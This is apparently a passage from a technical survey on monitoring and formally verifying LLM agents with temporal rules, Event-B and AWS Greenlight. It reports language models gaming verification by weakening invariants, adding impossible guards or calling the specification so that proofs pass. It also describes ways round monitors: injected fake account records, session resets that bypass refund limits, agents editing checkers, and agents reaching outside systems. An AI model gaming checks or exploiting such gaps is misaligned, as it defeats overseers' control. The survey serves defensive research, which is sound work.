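| Soteria | Shop, Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.3% → 0% | 46.5% → 90.4% |
| Soteria | Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% → 0% | 11.6% → 18.6% |
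| RefineAct | Simulated tools | 77% → 39% | 1.0 → 1.9 out of 3 |

The rows for Agent-C and for Soteria's airline and shop tests are the closest to comparable, but they use different versions of the benchmark, different language models and different sets of rules. Both count a task as a success only if the agent finishes it without a violation. Soteria's result on Toolathlon reverses if every finished task counts, even those with violations. By that measure, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks without a monitor and 18.6% with Soteria, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 16.3% to 9.3%.

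AgentSpec's success rate comes from a separate set of harmless tasks, so it measures only how much the rules interfere with such tasks. In RefineAct's test, one language model simulated the tools and another assigned the scores.

A monitor's results also depend on who sets it up. AgentSpec stopped every hazard in its developers' household tests. When Kamath and colleagues used it as a baseline with open-weight models, compliance averaged 82%, compared with 38% for unmonitored agents. In tests by He and colleagues on Toolathlon with Opus, 46.5% of runs with AgentSpec followed every rule, fewer than the 55.8% without a monitor. Developers have more reason to tune their own system than a competitor's, so these comparisons probably overstate the newer tools' advantage.

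### Generic rules on recorded attacks

If a few general rules were enough, developers would not have to write separate rules for every application. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, which require approval before an agent deletes something, turns off a protection, makes a payment, sends data outside, or changes a device's settings. They replayed recorded traces through an existing monitor, MonPoly, without running any agent.

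One set of traces came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the emails and other data an agent reads. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29.3%). On STAC, whose attacks reach a harmful result through a series of calls that each look harmless, the rules flagged the harmful last step in 347 of 483 cases (71.8%). STAC has no ordinary runs from which to calculate a false-alarm rate.

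A false-alarm rate of 29.3% would make an automatic block unusable in most jobs. If one run in a hundred were a successful attack, only about one alarm in 42 would be real. The 29.3% is also an average, and results vary widely by task. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs, because making payments is a banking agent's normal work.

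The temporal part of the rules had almost no effect in this test. AgentDojo's users send one message at the start and never get a turn to approve anything, so none of the traces contains an explicit approval. Rules that allowed an action "only after an approval" therefore never allowed it, and a simple list of forbidden words would have given the same results. In 52.5% of the τ-bench conversations, a customer gave permission before the agent changed anything, so the generic rules might raise fewer false alarms there, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks on which to test detection.

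Rules that use more of the trace did better. One such rule flags a transfer only if the recipient has never appeared as a sender or recipient in the customer's account data. Compared with the generic payment rule alone, it lowered false alarms in the banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 ordinary runs, but the change was in the same direction when runs from many language models were pooled.

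### Actions the agent has to take

A monitor can enforce a prohibition by not running the tool. Enforcing a duty is harder, because the monitor has to notice that something is missing and then get it done. One way is to check when the agent tries to finish. Toolathlon's rules, for example, require an agent that writes a file to read it back afterwards:

```
□ ( finish  →  ¬∃f ( ¬read(f)  S  write(f) ) )
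```

The formula allows the agent to finish only if every file it wrote to has been read since the last write. This turns an "eventually" requirement into a safety property that a monitor can check. Blocking the finish doesn't force the agent to read the file, though, and the agent may run out of steps first. Soteria also checks in advance that every successful path through the plan includes the required reads.

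In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026) built a checker that works out which required actions a car's voice assistant has left out. One policy says that when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close any window that is more than 20% open. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. If the assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, the checker returns two ready-made tool calls, one to close each front window. The checker also predicts the effects of proposed actions, so if the assistant had also planned to open every window to 50%, the checker would have prompted it to close all four.

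The checker also catches some false statements. If the assistant is about to say "I have closed all windows" but has made no call to close them, the checker returns the reply for correction. As with the shop's refund confirmations, this works only for facts recorded in the trace.

On 30 hidden test tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, the assistant succeeded at least once in three attempts on 24 tasks, compared with 20 for the organisers' baseline. It succeeded in all three attempts on 16 tasks, compared with 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The checks lengthened each turn from 3.2 to 19.2 seconds, a long wait for a driver, and each attempt used more than four times as many tokens. The results were worst on ambiguous requests, because code can check whether the assistant asked a question but not whether it should have.

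Coding agents often have duties that nobody wrote down. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a "Remember me" option to a website's login page. The code passed the functional tests, but the agent never added a server-side check to reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie kept working. The agent took no forbidden action, so a monitor that looked only for forbidden actions would not have caught the omission.

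Such omissions may be more common than forbidden actions. Among GLM-5.3 runs whose code passed the functional tests, 56.9% omitted a required safety action and 30.0% included a forbidden one. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned these labels, so the exact figures are uncertain. The same flaw in code can also sometimes be described as either an action or an omission.

Feng and colleagues then asked 14 models to list the missing actions in 240 traces that human engineers had checked. The best model found 49% of them. A model they trained for this task found 57.5%, and using it as a guard raised an agent's rate of secure task completion from 6.5% to 15.1%. This still falls far short of the car's checker, which can calculate exactly which windows to close because the manufacturer wrote the rule down.

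### The cost and fit of a rule

Formalising a policy can be fairly quick. He and colleagues spent a few hours on each of their three benchmarks and ended up with 24, 33 and 41 formulas. When they examined the results, they found that some formulas were wrong and others missing, and fixed these errors. A proof that the monitor enforces its formulas would have succeeded even with the faulty ones. Running real tasks is a good way to find such mistakes because people can see when a customer is refused something the policy allows.

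Benchmarks also measure how many successful tasks are lost to rules that sound harmless. An agent that writes a correct file but never reads it back has broken a Toolathlon rule, so its work doesn't count as a success. Many users would rather have the correct file than no file. The system's owner has to decide whether the rule is worth the lost tasks, and the experiment provides the figures for that decision.

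The zero violation rates deserve less weight because He and colleagues used the same formulas to block calls and to count violations. A monitor that worked as designed was therefore bound to score zero. If no formula mentioned the amount of a refund, a refund of the wrong amount would count as compliant. Treated only as a sample, 207 runs without a violation are still consistent with a true rate of up to 1.4%, at 95% confidence. The argument that the monitor checks every call is a better reason to expect no violations of the written rules.

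Fixed benchmarks are weakest at testing against attackers who know about the monitor. To test their rule about known recipients against such an attacker, Kekatos and colleagues added one line to the data the agent reads. The line was formatted to look like an entry in the customer's account records, with the attacker's account as the recipient. The rule then accepted 94% of the banking transfers it had previously flagged. They changed the rule to accept only recipients returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, and the same attack then failed every time. Both versions of the rule had given identical results on the original traces, so the benchmark alone could not have shown which was safe to use. The repaired rule would still fail against an attacker who controlled the system that answers the lookup.

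## Experiments in which language models write the formal model

Someone has to write the formulas that a monitor enforces or a prover checks. Writing an Event-B model takes training in logic, and even a moderately complex model can generate hundreds of proof obligations. If a language model could do most of this work, many more teams could use formal proof. But a proof only shows that a system meets its specification, and a language model can misread the requirements it is asked to specify, as RefineAct's planner did when it dropped the $1,000 condition on a bank transfer.

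### How Event-B Agent works

Despite its name, Event-B Agent is not an Event-B model of an agent. It is a language-model agent that reads requirements in English and writes an Event-B model of whatever system they describe. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Event-B Agent*, built it into Rodin, with GPT-5 as the language model. It works in five steps:

1. The language model divides the requirements among several refinement steps and describes in English how each detailed model should relate to the one before it.
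2. It writes the first model in a fixed format that follows Event-B's grammar. If the model doesn't compile, it receives the error messages and tries again.
3. ProB searches the model's states, within limits that the language model chooses. If ProB finds a run that breaks an invariant, the language model uses that run to repair the model.
4. Rodin generates the proof obligations and its automatic provers attempt them. When a proof fails, ordinary code compares it with seven common kinds of failure and suggests repairs. The language model picks one, such as strengthening a guard, adding an invariant or giving the prover a value to try.
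5. After each change to the model, Rodin replays every proof, in case the repair has broken an earlier one. Once the proofs are complete, or the attempts run out, the agent writes the next refinement.

One example is a program that finds the position *j* of the smallest number in a list *f*. The abstract model says only that when the search stops, *f(j)* is the smallest number. The refinement adds an index *i* that moves along the list, and a gluing invariant, slightly simplified here:

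```
searching = TRUE   ⇒   f(j) = min( f[0 .. i−1] )
```

While the search continues, *j* therefore marks the smallest number seen so far. When GPT-5 wrote a model from the same requirements without this loop, its `stop` event could end the search with any position as the answer. Another tool, PAT-Agent, wrote a model that passed model checking even though it could stop only if the smallest number was 3.

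### Results on 27 systems

Wang and colleagues tested Event-B Agent on 27 systems, including many of Abrial's own examples, and grouped them by their number of requirements.

| Group (nine systems each) | Requirements per system | Average proof obligations | Obligations proved | Requirements fulfilled | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3–8 | 89.22 | 99.5% | 94.2% | 37 minutes |
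| Medium | 9–13 | 173.7 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 83 minutes |
| Complex | 14–24 | 284.3 | 97.1% | 93.7% | 103 minutes |

The comparison included three other methods, all using GPT-5: writing the model without repairs, using the coding agent Cursor with access to ProB, and using a version of PAT-Agent adapted to Event-B. Rodin's automatic provers attempted the proof obligations of the models each method produced. A requirement counts as covered if it appears in the model without errors, and as fulfilled if the provers also discharge every obligation associated with it.

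| Method | Obligations proved | Requirements covered | Requirements fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without repairs | 89.2% | 92.5% | 69.0% |
| Cursor | 90.1% | 89.3% | 68.9% |
| PAT-Agent, adapted | 95.6% | 92.1% | 75.8% |
| Event-B Agent | 97.9% | 97.1% | 93.8% |

Refinement and the suggested repairs both contributed to this result. With neither, the agent fulfilled 77.0% of requirements. Refinement alone raised the figure to 83.5%, and suggested repairs alone to 86.7%. The agent did slightly better without refinement on the simple systems, but on the complex ones, leaving it out lowered the figure from 93.7% to 75.5%. Refinement divides a large proof into smaller ones, which is also why people use it.

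These are good results for about an hour and a quarter of computing per system, but with 284 obligations, a 97.1% success rate leaves about eight unproved, and any of them could concern the property that matters most. Someone who knows Event-B still has to find out whether each failure comes from a weak prover or a faulty model.

The figures for fulfilled requirements may also be too high. They rest on the assumption that a requirement proved in an abstract model still holds in every later refinement. This is guaranteed only if the refinement obligations are proved, and the provers discharged 82.1% of those in the complex group. The language model labels its own formulas to show which requirement each one represents, so a formula with the right label and a subtly wrong meaning could count as a success. GPT-5's training data may also include published solutions to Abrial's examples, which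 would make those examples easier for it than a company's own requirements.

### Model checking without proofs

*PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relies on model checking alone. The tool writes models in CSP#, a relative of CSP, for the PAT model checker. The user supplies a description of the system and a list of properties, each with the result they expect. The language model o3-mini plans the formal model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes it. If PAT's results differ from the expected ones, the tool repairs the model, for up to five rounds.

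In one example, the user expects that a car can never drive without its owner inside. PAT finds a run in which the owner starts the engine and gets out, and the car drives off. The tool then tightens the guard on `start_driving`.

Zuo and colleagues tested their method on 40 systems with 133 properties. The first draft gave every expected answer for 30 systems, rising to 31 after one round of repairs, 35 after two and all 40 after five. Single language models that wrote the code directly gave every expected answer for 15 to 21 systems. Zuo and colleagues' method took a median of 4.34 minutes per system, far less than Event-B Agent takes, although the two studies used different systems.

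The perfect score mainly shows that the tool always reached its own stopping condition, because the repair loop stops when every property gives the expected answer. The systems also had an average of just over three properties each. Model checking covers only the finite model that PAT explores, whereas a proof about the search program can cover lists of any length. One advantage of PAT-Agent over a set of invariants is that the user can require some useful state to be reachable, and a model that does nothing would fail that test.

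### Repairing existing models

In the 2025 workshop paper *On Effectiveness of Formal Model Repair by Large Language Models*, Carvalho, Kobayashi and Ishikawa studied a narrower task, repairing faulty models. They removed one guard or action at a time from three of Abrial's textbook models, which produced 353 faulty versions. For each version, they gave OpenAI's o3-mini the faulty model and the names of the unproved obligations, and let it add or remove guards, actions and invariants. They didn't let it remove events, because it could then have "repaired" a faulty event by deleting it.

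The first suggestion led to a fully proved model in 252 cases (71%). With up to two retries, each with feedback on what had gone wrong, the number rose to 295 (84%). Some failures came from confusing a condition with an effect. For example, when the missing guard was `ml_out_10 = FALSE`, o3-mini suggested the action `ml_out_10 := FALSE`, which changes the variable instead of checking it.

Every fault in this test was a single line missing from a carefully written model, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the method would repair a model that misrepresents its requirements throughout. A repair also counted as a success if all the proofs succeeded, even if the repaired model did not resemble the original.

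### Repairs that prove the wrong thing

Suppose a language model writes the shop's refund event and forgets the guard on the daily total. Rodin can't prove that *paid* stays within 500. The correct repair is to add the guard, but either of these changes would also complete the proof:

```
weaken the invariant    paid ≤ 500   becomes   paid ≤ 500  ∨  paid > 500
strengthen the guard    amount ≥ 1   becomes   amount ≥ 1  ∧  amount < 1
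```

The new invariant is true of every number, so the agent can refund any amount. The new guard is never true, so nobody can get a refund. An agent that judges a repair only by whether the proof succeeds has no basis for choosing a correct repair over either of these.

A language model's repair can satisfy the invariant and still be wrong in a way that is hard to spot. Carvalho and colleagues describe a model of a car park in which the `enter` event is missing the action that adds one to the number of cars. A language model may instead add an action that sets the number to any value up to the capacity. The invariant holds, but when one car enters, the number can change from three to ten or to zero.

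Event-B Agent itself made a mistake of this kind on a sorting program, according to *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team. The program repeatedly finds the smallest number in the unsorted part of a list and moves it to the front of that part. To complete a proof, Event-B Agent added guards that allow the move only if the smallest number is already at the front. The proof then succeeds, but the program gets stuck on any list that needs sorting, such as 3, 1, 2. Event-B Agent runs ProB before it starts on the proofs, so that first search can't find a deadlock that a later repair introduces.

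The later paper proposes ProGS, a tool that arranges the model's events as a tree of cases. When ProGS adds a guard to one event, it also adds events for the situations the guard excludes. Wang and colleagues report that ProGS outperformed existing tools on 27 systems.

Strengthening a guard is often the right repair. In the search program, Event-B Agent added the guard *i* ≥ 1 to an event that moves the index along the list. This guard excludes no state the program can reach, since *i* starts at 1 and only increases. A reviewer can therefore check whether each new guard excludes any state that the system has to handle.

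New axioms need the same scrutiny. In the Event-B Agent tests, 19% of the successful repair steps changed the model and the proof together, for instance by adding an axiom. An axiom stating that every list is sorted would pass a consistency check in ProB and make a sorting program very easy to verify.

### Checking what the author meant

ProB can animate a model, letting a person step through it and see which events are possible at each point. The shop's manager could try to refund 40 and find that no refund is available. Trying to sort 3, 1, 2 would expose the faulty sorting program just as quickly. Like any test, animation covers only the runs somebody tries. Neither the Event-B Agent paper nor the workshop study measured how many mistakes people find this way.

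Another option is to translate the model back into plain language and ask the author to confirm it. Guta and Kusper (2025), in *LLM-based framework to support the construction of valid formal models*, tried this with UML, a widely used diagram notation, rather than Event-B. A language model turned the requirements for a web shop into diagrams. Fixed rules, which are easier to check than a second language model, then turned the diagrams back into English, and the tool showed the result beside each original requirement.

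The translations were accurate in form but not much use to a shopkeeper. "Add item to cart with quantity" came back as a list of database fields, with a note that the item had "no public operations". Guta and Kusper conclude that a mechanical translation is not enough, because the author thinks about customers and carts while the translation describes data types. They do not report how many errors authors caught, and they say the tool is not ready for practical use.

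Zuo and colleagues measured a form of user review in a study with 20 participants. PAT-Agent's interface shows the extracted variables and actions in tables, and people can correct them before the tool writes the model. Half the participants used this interface, and half used any other resources they liked, including language models. With the interface, 99.6% of the properties participants wrote were valid and matched the intended meaning, compared with 75.0% without it. Participants took an average of 12.9 minutes per system with the interface and 17.1 minutes without it.

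This study is the best evidence here that ordinary users can check a generated specification, but the task was easier than real work. The researchers gave participants clear descriptions of four systems and their requirements, so nobody had to discover that their own requirements were vague. The study also tested the whole interface at once, so it doesn't show how much the tables helped.

Mutation testing checks a specification automatically by adding deliberate mistakes to the program, much as Moon and Varshney's gates added them to a proof. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) applied 40 kinds of mutation to 794 Dafny programs. They examined some of the undetected mistakes and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

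*Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a language model's weak specification for a Java program that switches a letter between lower and upper case. The specification covers only lower-case letters and requires only that the result be a capital letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. The specification received a mutation-based score of 0.36, compared with 0.94 for an exact one and 0.09 for one that required nothing. The verifier accepted all three. The score can therefore rank specifications, but it doesn't show what to fix. Mutation can also miss an empty rule, as Moon and Varshney's gates did.

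Mutation can't detect a specification that is precise but wrong. If the language model writes a refund limit of 5,000 instead of 500, a program with a limit of 5,001 still fails the proof, so the specification looks strong. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, therefore compared two readings of the same text. One language model turned the numerical entry criteria for a clinical trial into a Dafny specification. Another independently wrote a program from the same criteria, and Dafny checked whether the program met the specification.

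When GPT-4.1-mini played both roles, the two readings agreed on 54 of the 91 trials that allowed a comparison (59.3%). In another 26.4%, they gave conflicting limits for the same quantity. A pairing of two newer models, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed on only 34.4%. In an earlier version of the test, both roles received the same list of facts already extracted from the text. Verification succeeded at the first attempt in 50 of 52 cases, and the mutation check caught every deliberate mistake, but neither result could have revealed an error in that list.

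The disagreement rate overstates how often language models misread a text, because the two roles had different instructions. One set called for the literal wording and the other for limits that the text only implied. If a trial was open to "adults under 65", the first reading might include only the upper limit, while the second might add a minimum age of 18. Agreement doesn't prove that a reading is correct, because both models can make the same mistake. In one case the program agreed with the specification only because it called the specification instead of computing the answer itself.

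A disagreement is still useful if somebody takes it back to the author. Suppose that under one reading of the shop's limit, the total resets at midnight, and under another it covers the previous 24 hours. A model checker could find a run that only the first reading permits, such as a refund of 400 at 11 p.m. and another at 1 a.m. The manager can say whether that should be allowed without reading either formula.

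## How deployed agents depart from their formal models

A shop no longer has to build its own monitor to limit what an agent can refund. In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a preview of AWS Greenlight, which enforces a company's rules on its agents. Amazon advertises the service as a mathematical proof that the agents stay within those rules. How useful the proof is to the shop depends on how closely the running service matches the model behind it.

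### What AWS Greenlight does

Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. The company selects source material, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it.
2. Automated reasoning, which derives conclusions by logic, flags rules that conflict and looks for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access.
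3. Staff see which scenarios and which recorded calls a proposed rule would block, and decide whether to approve it.
4. Software outside the agent checks each tool call against the approved rules. The agent can use only the tools and network destinations that the company has opened.
5. After deployment, Greenlight can propose changes to the rules based on what the agent has been doing. Staff review these too.

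The search in step 2 resembles what ProB does with an Event-B model. If Greenlight finds a series of tool calls that breaks a rule, it shows the series as a counterexample. Shawn Bice, AWS vice-president for AI services, explained this in an interview for Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* (2026). He called the absence of a counterexample a mathematical proof that the agent stays within its defined limits.

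Amazon's executives have described the result differently. ITWeb reported that Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said in his launch speech that the logic rules out "any way an agent can break a specified rule" and any chance of misinterpretation. The company's launch post, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026), concludes that agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks". Bice was more careful, telling Computertrends that the proof covers only the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several.

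Garman's first claim is compatible with Bice's caveat if the listener notices the word "specified". The claim about misinterpretation is harder to defend, because a language model drafts the rules, and in Maji's tests two language-model readings of the same text often disagreed. Automated reasoning begins after the drafting, so it will find a misread procedure only if the mistake conflicts with something else. Otherwise the customer depends on the staff who approve the rules to catch it.

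The launch reports mostly describe what customers intend to do. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing technology, wants to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks, and Delta Air Lines plans to check that its agents follow airline policy. None of the reports cites an independent evaluation, so they give no outside figure for how many faulty rules reviewers miss or how much useful work the service blocks. Amazon has more than a decade of experience with automated reasoning, which it uses to determine who can access a customer's stored data. But the permissions it analyses there are already written in a formal language, which is not usually true of company policies such as refund procedures.

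### Two refunds at once

The refund machine checks the limit and adds to the total in one indivisible step, but a web service may not. Suppose the shop has paid 400 of its 500 limit when two refunds of 80 arrive together:

| Moment | First refund | Second refund | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the total, 400 | | 400 |
| 2 | | reads the total, 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 + 80 is within 500, so it pays | | 480 |
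| 4 | | 400 + 80 is within 500, so it pays | 560 |

The proof is still correct, but the service takes smaller steps than the model. An engineer can put those steps into the model by splitting the refund event in two:

```
variables   paid, pending        (pending: refunds checked but not yet paid)

check   any new request r where  paid + amount(r) ≤ 500
        then   pending := pending ∪ {r}

pay     any r where  r ∈ pending
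        then   paid := paid + amount(r);   pending := pending without r
```

Rodin can't prove that `pay` keeps the total within 500, because other payments may have gone out since the check. ProB would find the run in the table. The repair is to count the pending money as well:

```
guard of check   paid + total(pending) + amount(r) ≤ 500
invariant        paid + total(pending) ≤ 500
```

With 400 paid and 80 pending, the second refund would bring the sum to 560, so `check` rejects it. The `pay` event only moves money from pending to paid, which leaves the sum unchanged. The service still has to perform `check` as a single step, but this is much easier than performing the whole refund as one, and an ordinary database transaction is enough.

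AWS has published a similar example for Dogwood, a policy language it released in August 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar, Dogwood's predecessor, evaluates each request by itself, whereas a Dogwood rule can refer to what the agent has already done. Suppose a rule caps total transfers at $5,000, and three requests to transfer $2,000 arrive before any transfer has finished. If the rule adds up responses, it counts nothing yet and allows all three. Changing one word makes it add up requests instead, so that it denies the third.

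Counting requests creates a problem when the bank never answers, because the shop doesn't know whether the customer got the money. Leaving the 80 in *pending* keeps the total within the limit but reduces what other customers can receive. Removing it could let the total pass 500 if the payment did go through. The engineer has to choose between the two and should include the choice in the model as another event.

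Rules about past events also lose some of the analysis that makes Greenlight attractive. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated reasoning tools do not support Dogwood's conditions on past events, so nobody could formally analyse a set of rules that used them. AWS describes Strands Box, a sandbox that is one of the two places where Greenlight enforces its rules, as "powered by Dogwood", but the launch reports do not explain whether Greenlight can now analyse such rules. Without this analysis, software can still enforce a spending limit call by call, but the shop would lose the advance search for a series of calls that gets round the limit.

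### Which total the rule adds up

The variable *paid* in the Event-B model is a single total for the whole shop. In Amazon's hosted version of Dogwood, a rule can add up only the events in one session, which is a series of requests that carry the same identifier. The caller supplies the identifier, and AWS's developer documentation, *Temporal policies*, warns that starting a new session starts a new count.

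If the shop's software opens a session for each complaint, the agent can refund 500 per complaint, or 5,000 over ten complaints, even though the policy engine applies the rule correctly every time. Adding or updating a rule about history has a similar effect, because it ends the open sessions and new ones begin with an empty history. If the manager updates such a rule at noon, after the agent has refunded 400, the agent can refund another 500 that afternoon.

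The shop can avoid both problems by keeping the total in its own database and having the refund tool check it there. An engineer could also have caught them in the model by giving each session its own total and trying to prove that the totals together stay within 500. That proof fails as soon as there are two sessions, but only someone who has read the documentation would think to include sessions in the model.

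In the documentation's example of an approval rule, the formula is looser than its description. The rule allows an agent to sell shares only if somebody approved the sale within the past hour, but the formula checks only that an approval for the same stock and number of shares occurred in that time. One approval to sell 100 shares would also cover a second sale of 100 shares of the same stock within the hour, just as one approval covered repeated payments in the temporal rules described earlier.

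### One run, two logs

Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, give an example in which nobody disputes the rule or what the agents did, yet the rule's verdict depends on how somebody wrote the log. The rule is that after one agent acquires a resource, nobody may acquire it again until there has been a release. A main agent acquires a file, *r*, and has a sub-agent work on it. Here are two logs of that run:

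```
log A   acquire(main, r)   release(main, r)   acquire(sub, r)   release(sub, r)
log B   acquire(main, r)   acquire(sub, r)    release(sub, r)   release(main, r)
```

Log A satisfies the rule and log B violates it because one records the main agent releasing the file when it delegated the work, and the other when the sub-agent finished. It may be impossible to tell from the run which is correct, since delegating a task is not quite the same as releasing a file. Whoever writes the logging code decides when to record the release, probably without realising that the decision affects compliance.

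The shop could have this problem with a rule of one refund per order. If the bank rejects a transfer and the tool tries again, a log of customer requests contains one refund and a log of transfers contains two.

Rodin checks the link between a detailed Event-B model and an abstract one, but usually nobody checks the logging code that links real events to a model. Barke and Murali argue that this mapping should be a carefully defined formal object. A precaution that takes less work would be to write the log in each plausible way, run the monitor on every version, and ask a person about any run for which the monitor's results differ.

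Teams of agents also make it hard to find an invariant. Barke and Murali describe a coding agent that starts several sub-agents to reorganise related functions. The sub-agents may change the code in different orders, and one may rename a function before another updates the calls to it. A condition such as "every function the code calls exists" is true at the start and the end but not in between, so it isn't an invariant. Barke and Murali suggest modelling the log of changes instead, with rules for the order in which agents commit them. Amazon plans to add support for multi-agent systems to Greenlight.

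### Acts that the model leaves out

A rule can refer only to the events and variables in the model. In another of Barke and Murali's examples, an email agent must answer any message from ABC unless it came from a no-reply address. The model's only events are reading an email and sending one. The agent reads a message from ABC, leaks a password and sends the reply. The log contains only the reading and the sending, so the run satisfies the rule.

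Barke and Murali's remedy is to forbid everything that the model doesn't expressly allow. If the agent may only read and reply to email, a system that enforces those permissions can stop a separate attempt to leak the password. Greenlight and the AgentCore policy engine also deny by default. Denying by default doesn't help if the agent puts the password in the reply, because replying is permitted and the model has no variable for what a message reveals. The PIN hidden in refund amounts leaked in the same way.

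Byron Cook of AWS, interviewed in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*, worries most about agents that appear correct but have a gap in their policy that gives them authority to do something nobody intended. He says formal verification eliminates this risk by "proving no such risk can exist". That is true of gaps that break a stated property, but no search for counterexamples would have reported the repeated refunds of order 17, because nobody had written a property about them.

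Checking an agent's tool calls can't enforce a rule that requires the agent to act. Bice told Computertrends that an airline could give its agent the rule "never leave passengers stranded". Software that checks tool calls can block a cancellation until the passenger has another booking. But if a storm cancels the flight and the agent does nothing, the passenger is stranded and there is no call to block. The airline needs a liveness property, or a deadline after which ordinary software passes the case to a person. In August, liveness properties were still on Dogwood's list of planned features.

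### Conditions that need judgement

A program can calculate whether "the total is at most 500" is true, but many rules in a company handbook depend on a condition that somebody has to judge. Barke and Murali give the example of a cooking agent that must not use rotten food. They note that recent tools either have a language model judge each case or have it write a program that does.

Suppose a shop's refund agent may pay only for damaged goods and uses an image model to examine each customer's photograph. An Event-B proof can show that the agent never pays without a verdict of "damaged". If 1,000 customers each send a photograph of an undamaged item and the image model wrongly judges 2% of the items damaged, the shop pays 20 refunds that its policy forbids. The log shows no violations, because every refund has the required verdict.

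Engineers can measure this error rate by sampling, as with other learned components, and a cautious one would report it alongside the proof. Combining several judgements is harder. A language model might answer yes both when asked whether an item is damaged and when asked whether it is in perfect condition. An Event-B model would probably contain an axiom that an item can't be both, and the proofs would rely on it. Barke and Murali point out that researchers still lack a good formal account of which such conditions imply or exclude each other, and of how a later observation changes an earlier verdict. Until they have one, software can at least run both queries and raise an alarm when the answers conflict, as the policing functions do for road signs.

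Even this treatment does not work for some harms. Barke and Murali leave out rules such as a ban on graphic images, because what counts as graphic depends on cultural context.

### Agents that change themselves

Engineers who verify ordinary software normally run the same program they verified. An agent, however, can revise its memory, plans and instructions while it works, or write and run new code. Its later behaviour then depends on material that did not exist when the engineers verified it.

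A proof based on the arbitrary-choice model still holds under most of these departures because the model already allows any request at any time. Verification of a plan no longer applies if the agent replaces it, and a bound from sampled runs may not hold once the agent can draw on a month of its own notes. Even the arbitrary-choice proof fails if the agent can edit the checking software. Greenlight's rules run in a separate engine partly for this reason, and UA.News' *Amazon’s AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*, a summary of a Fortune report, adds that the agent can't see the rules.

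Memory can also make a mistake look like evidence. Suppose the refund agent wrongly notes that the manager has approved refunds for all late parcels. The next day it reads the note and treats it as an approval. For such cases, Barke and Murali propose that an agent may act on a belief only if the belief follows from the agent's observable history. They allow this history to include memory, so the shop would need to add that the agent's own notes are not evidence of approval.

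Barke and Murali's second rule forbids acting on a belief that later evidence has contradicted. If the agent reads that a parcel is lost, and the courier's website then shows a signature for it, the agent may no longer refund the parcel as lost. A monitor could enforce this rule fairly easily for a courier's status codes, but for beliefs in ordinary language, another fallible model would have to detect the contradictions.

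The rules can change too. Greenlight proposes rules based on an agent's past behaviour, which is useful when experienced staff follow a sensible practice that nobody wrote down. It could also turn a bad habit into policy. If the agent has been refunding orders under 20 without asking for a photograph, a rule inferred from its logs might permit this, and a busy reviewer might approve the rule because it blocks none of the recorded calls. To avoid a similar circularity, Moon and Varshney hid the source code from the model that wrote their safety property. A reviewer at the shop could similarly write down the intended rule before looking at the proposed one.

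### Routes outside the model

ITPro's *Big tech is still talking about the ‘foundations’ of AI adoption* (2026) describes 2026 as a year "rocked by high-profile 'rogue AI' incidents". In July and August, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents running their models had reached the systems of outside organisations during tests. Those events contradict the assumption of effect exclusivity, which is that the agent can reach the world only through the modelled interface. The containment theorem is conditional on that assumption, so the events don't refute it, but they are a good reason to test the assumption separately.

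Ordinary configuration can also break it. AWS states on its security blog that its agent policies apply to tool traffic that passes through its gateway. Anything the agent can reach without the gateway is outside the policy. According to the documentation for Dogwood's hosted version, rules about history do not control requests between a gateway and its targets if they are in different accounts or regions. A company that moves a service to another region could therefore lose a protection without changing any rule. An engineer should re-examine the list of routes after every change to the network.

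### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Each of these gaps is a difference between a small model and the system it describes. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose applying the same kind of reasoning to a far larger model, one that covers an AI system's effects on the physical world. Their proposal has three parts:

```
world model     what could follow from each of the AI's actions, and how likely it is
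specification   which outcomes are acceptable
verifier        a proof, or a bound on the probability, that the AI's actions
                lead only to acceptable outcomes in the world model
```

An Event-B user would recognise all three, since the refund machine is a world model with one variable, its invariant is the specification, and Rodin is the verifier. But the approach is intended for more complex systems. An AI that manages an electricity grid, for example, would need a world model that includes power stations, weather and demand. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach.

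In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that a proof concerns symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. For the threats that worry people most, he doubts that anyone can write a sufficiently detailed model or measure the starting conditions well enough to use it. If so, strong guarantees would be available only for rough approximations of what an AI does.

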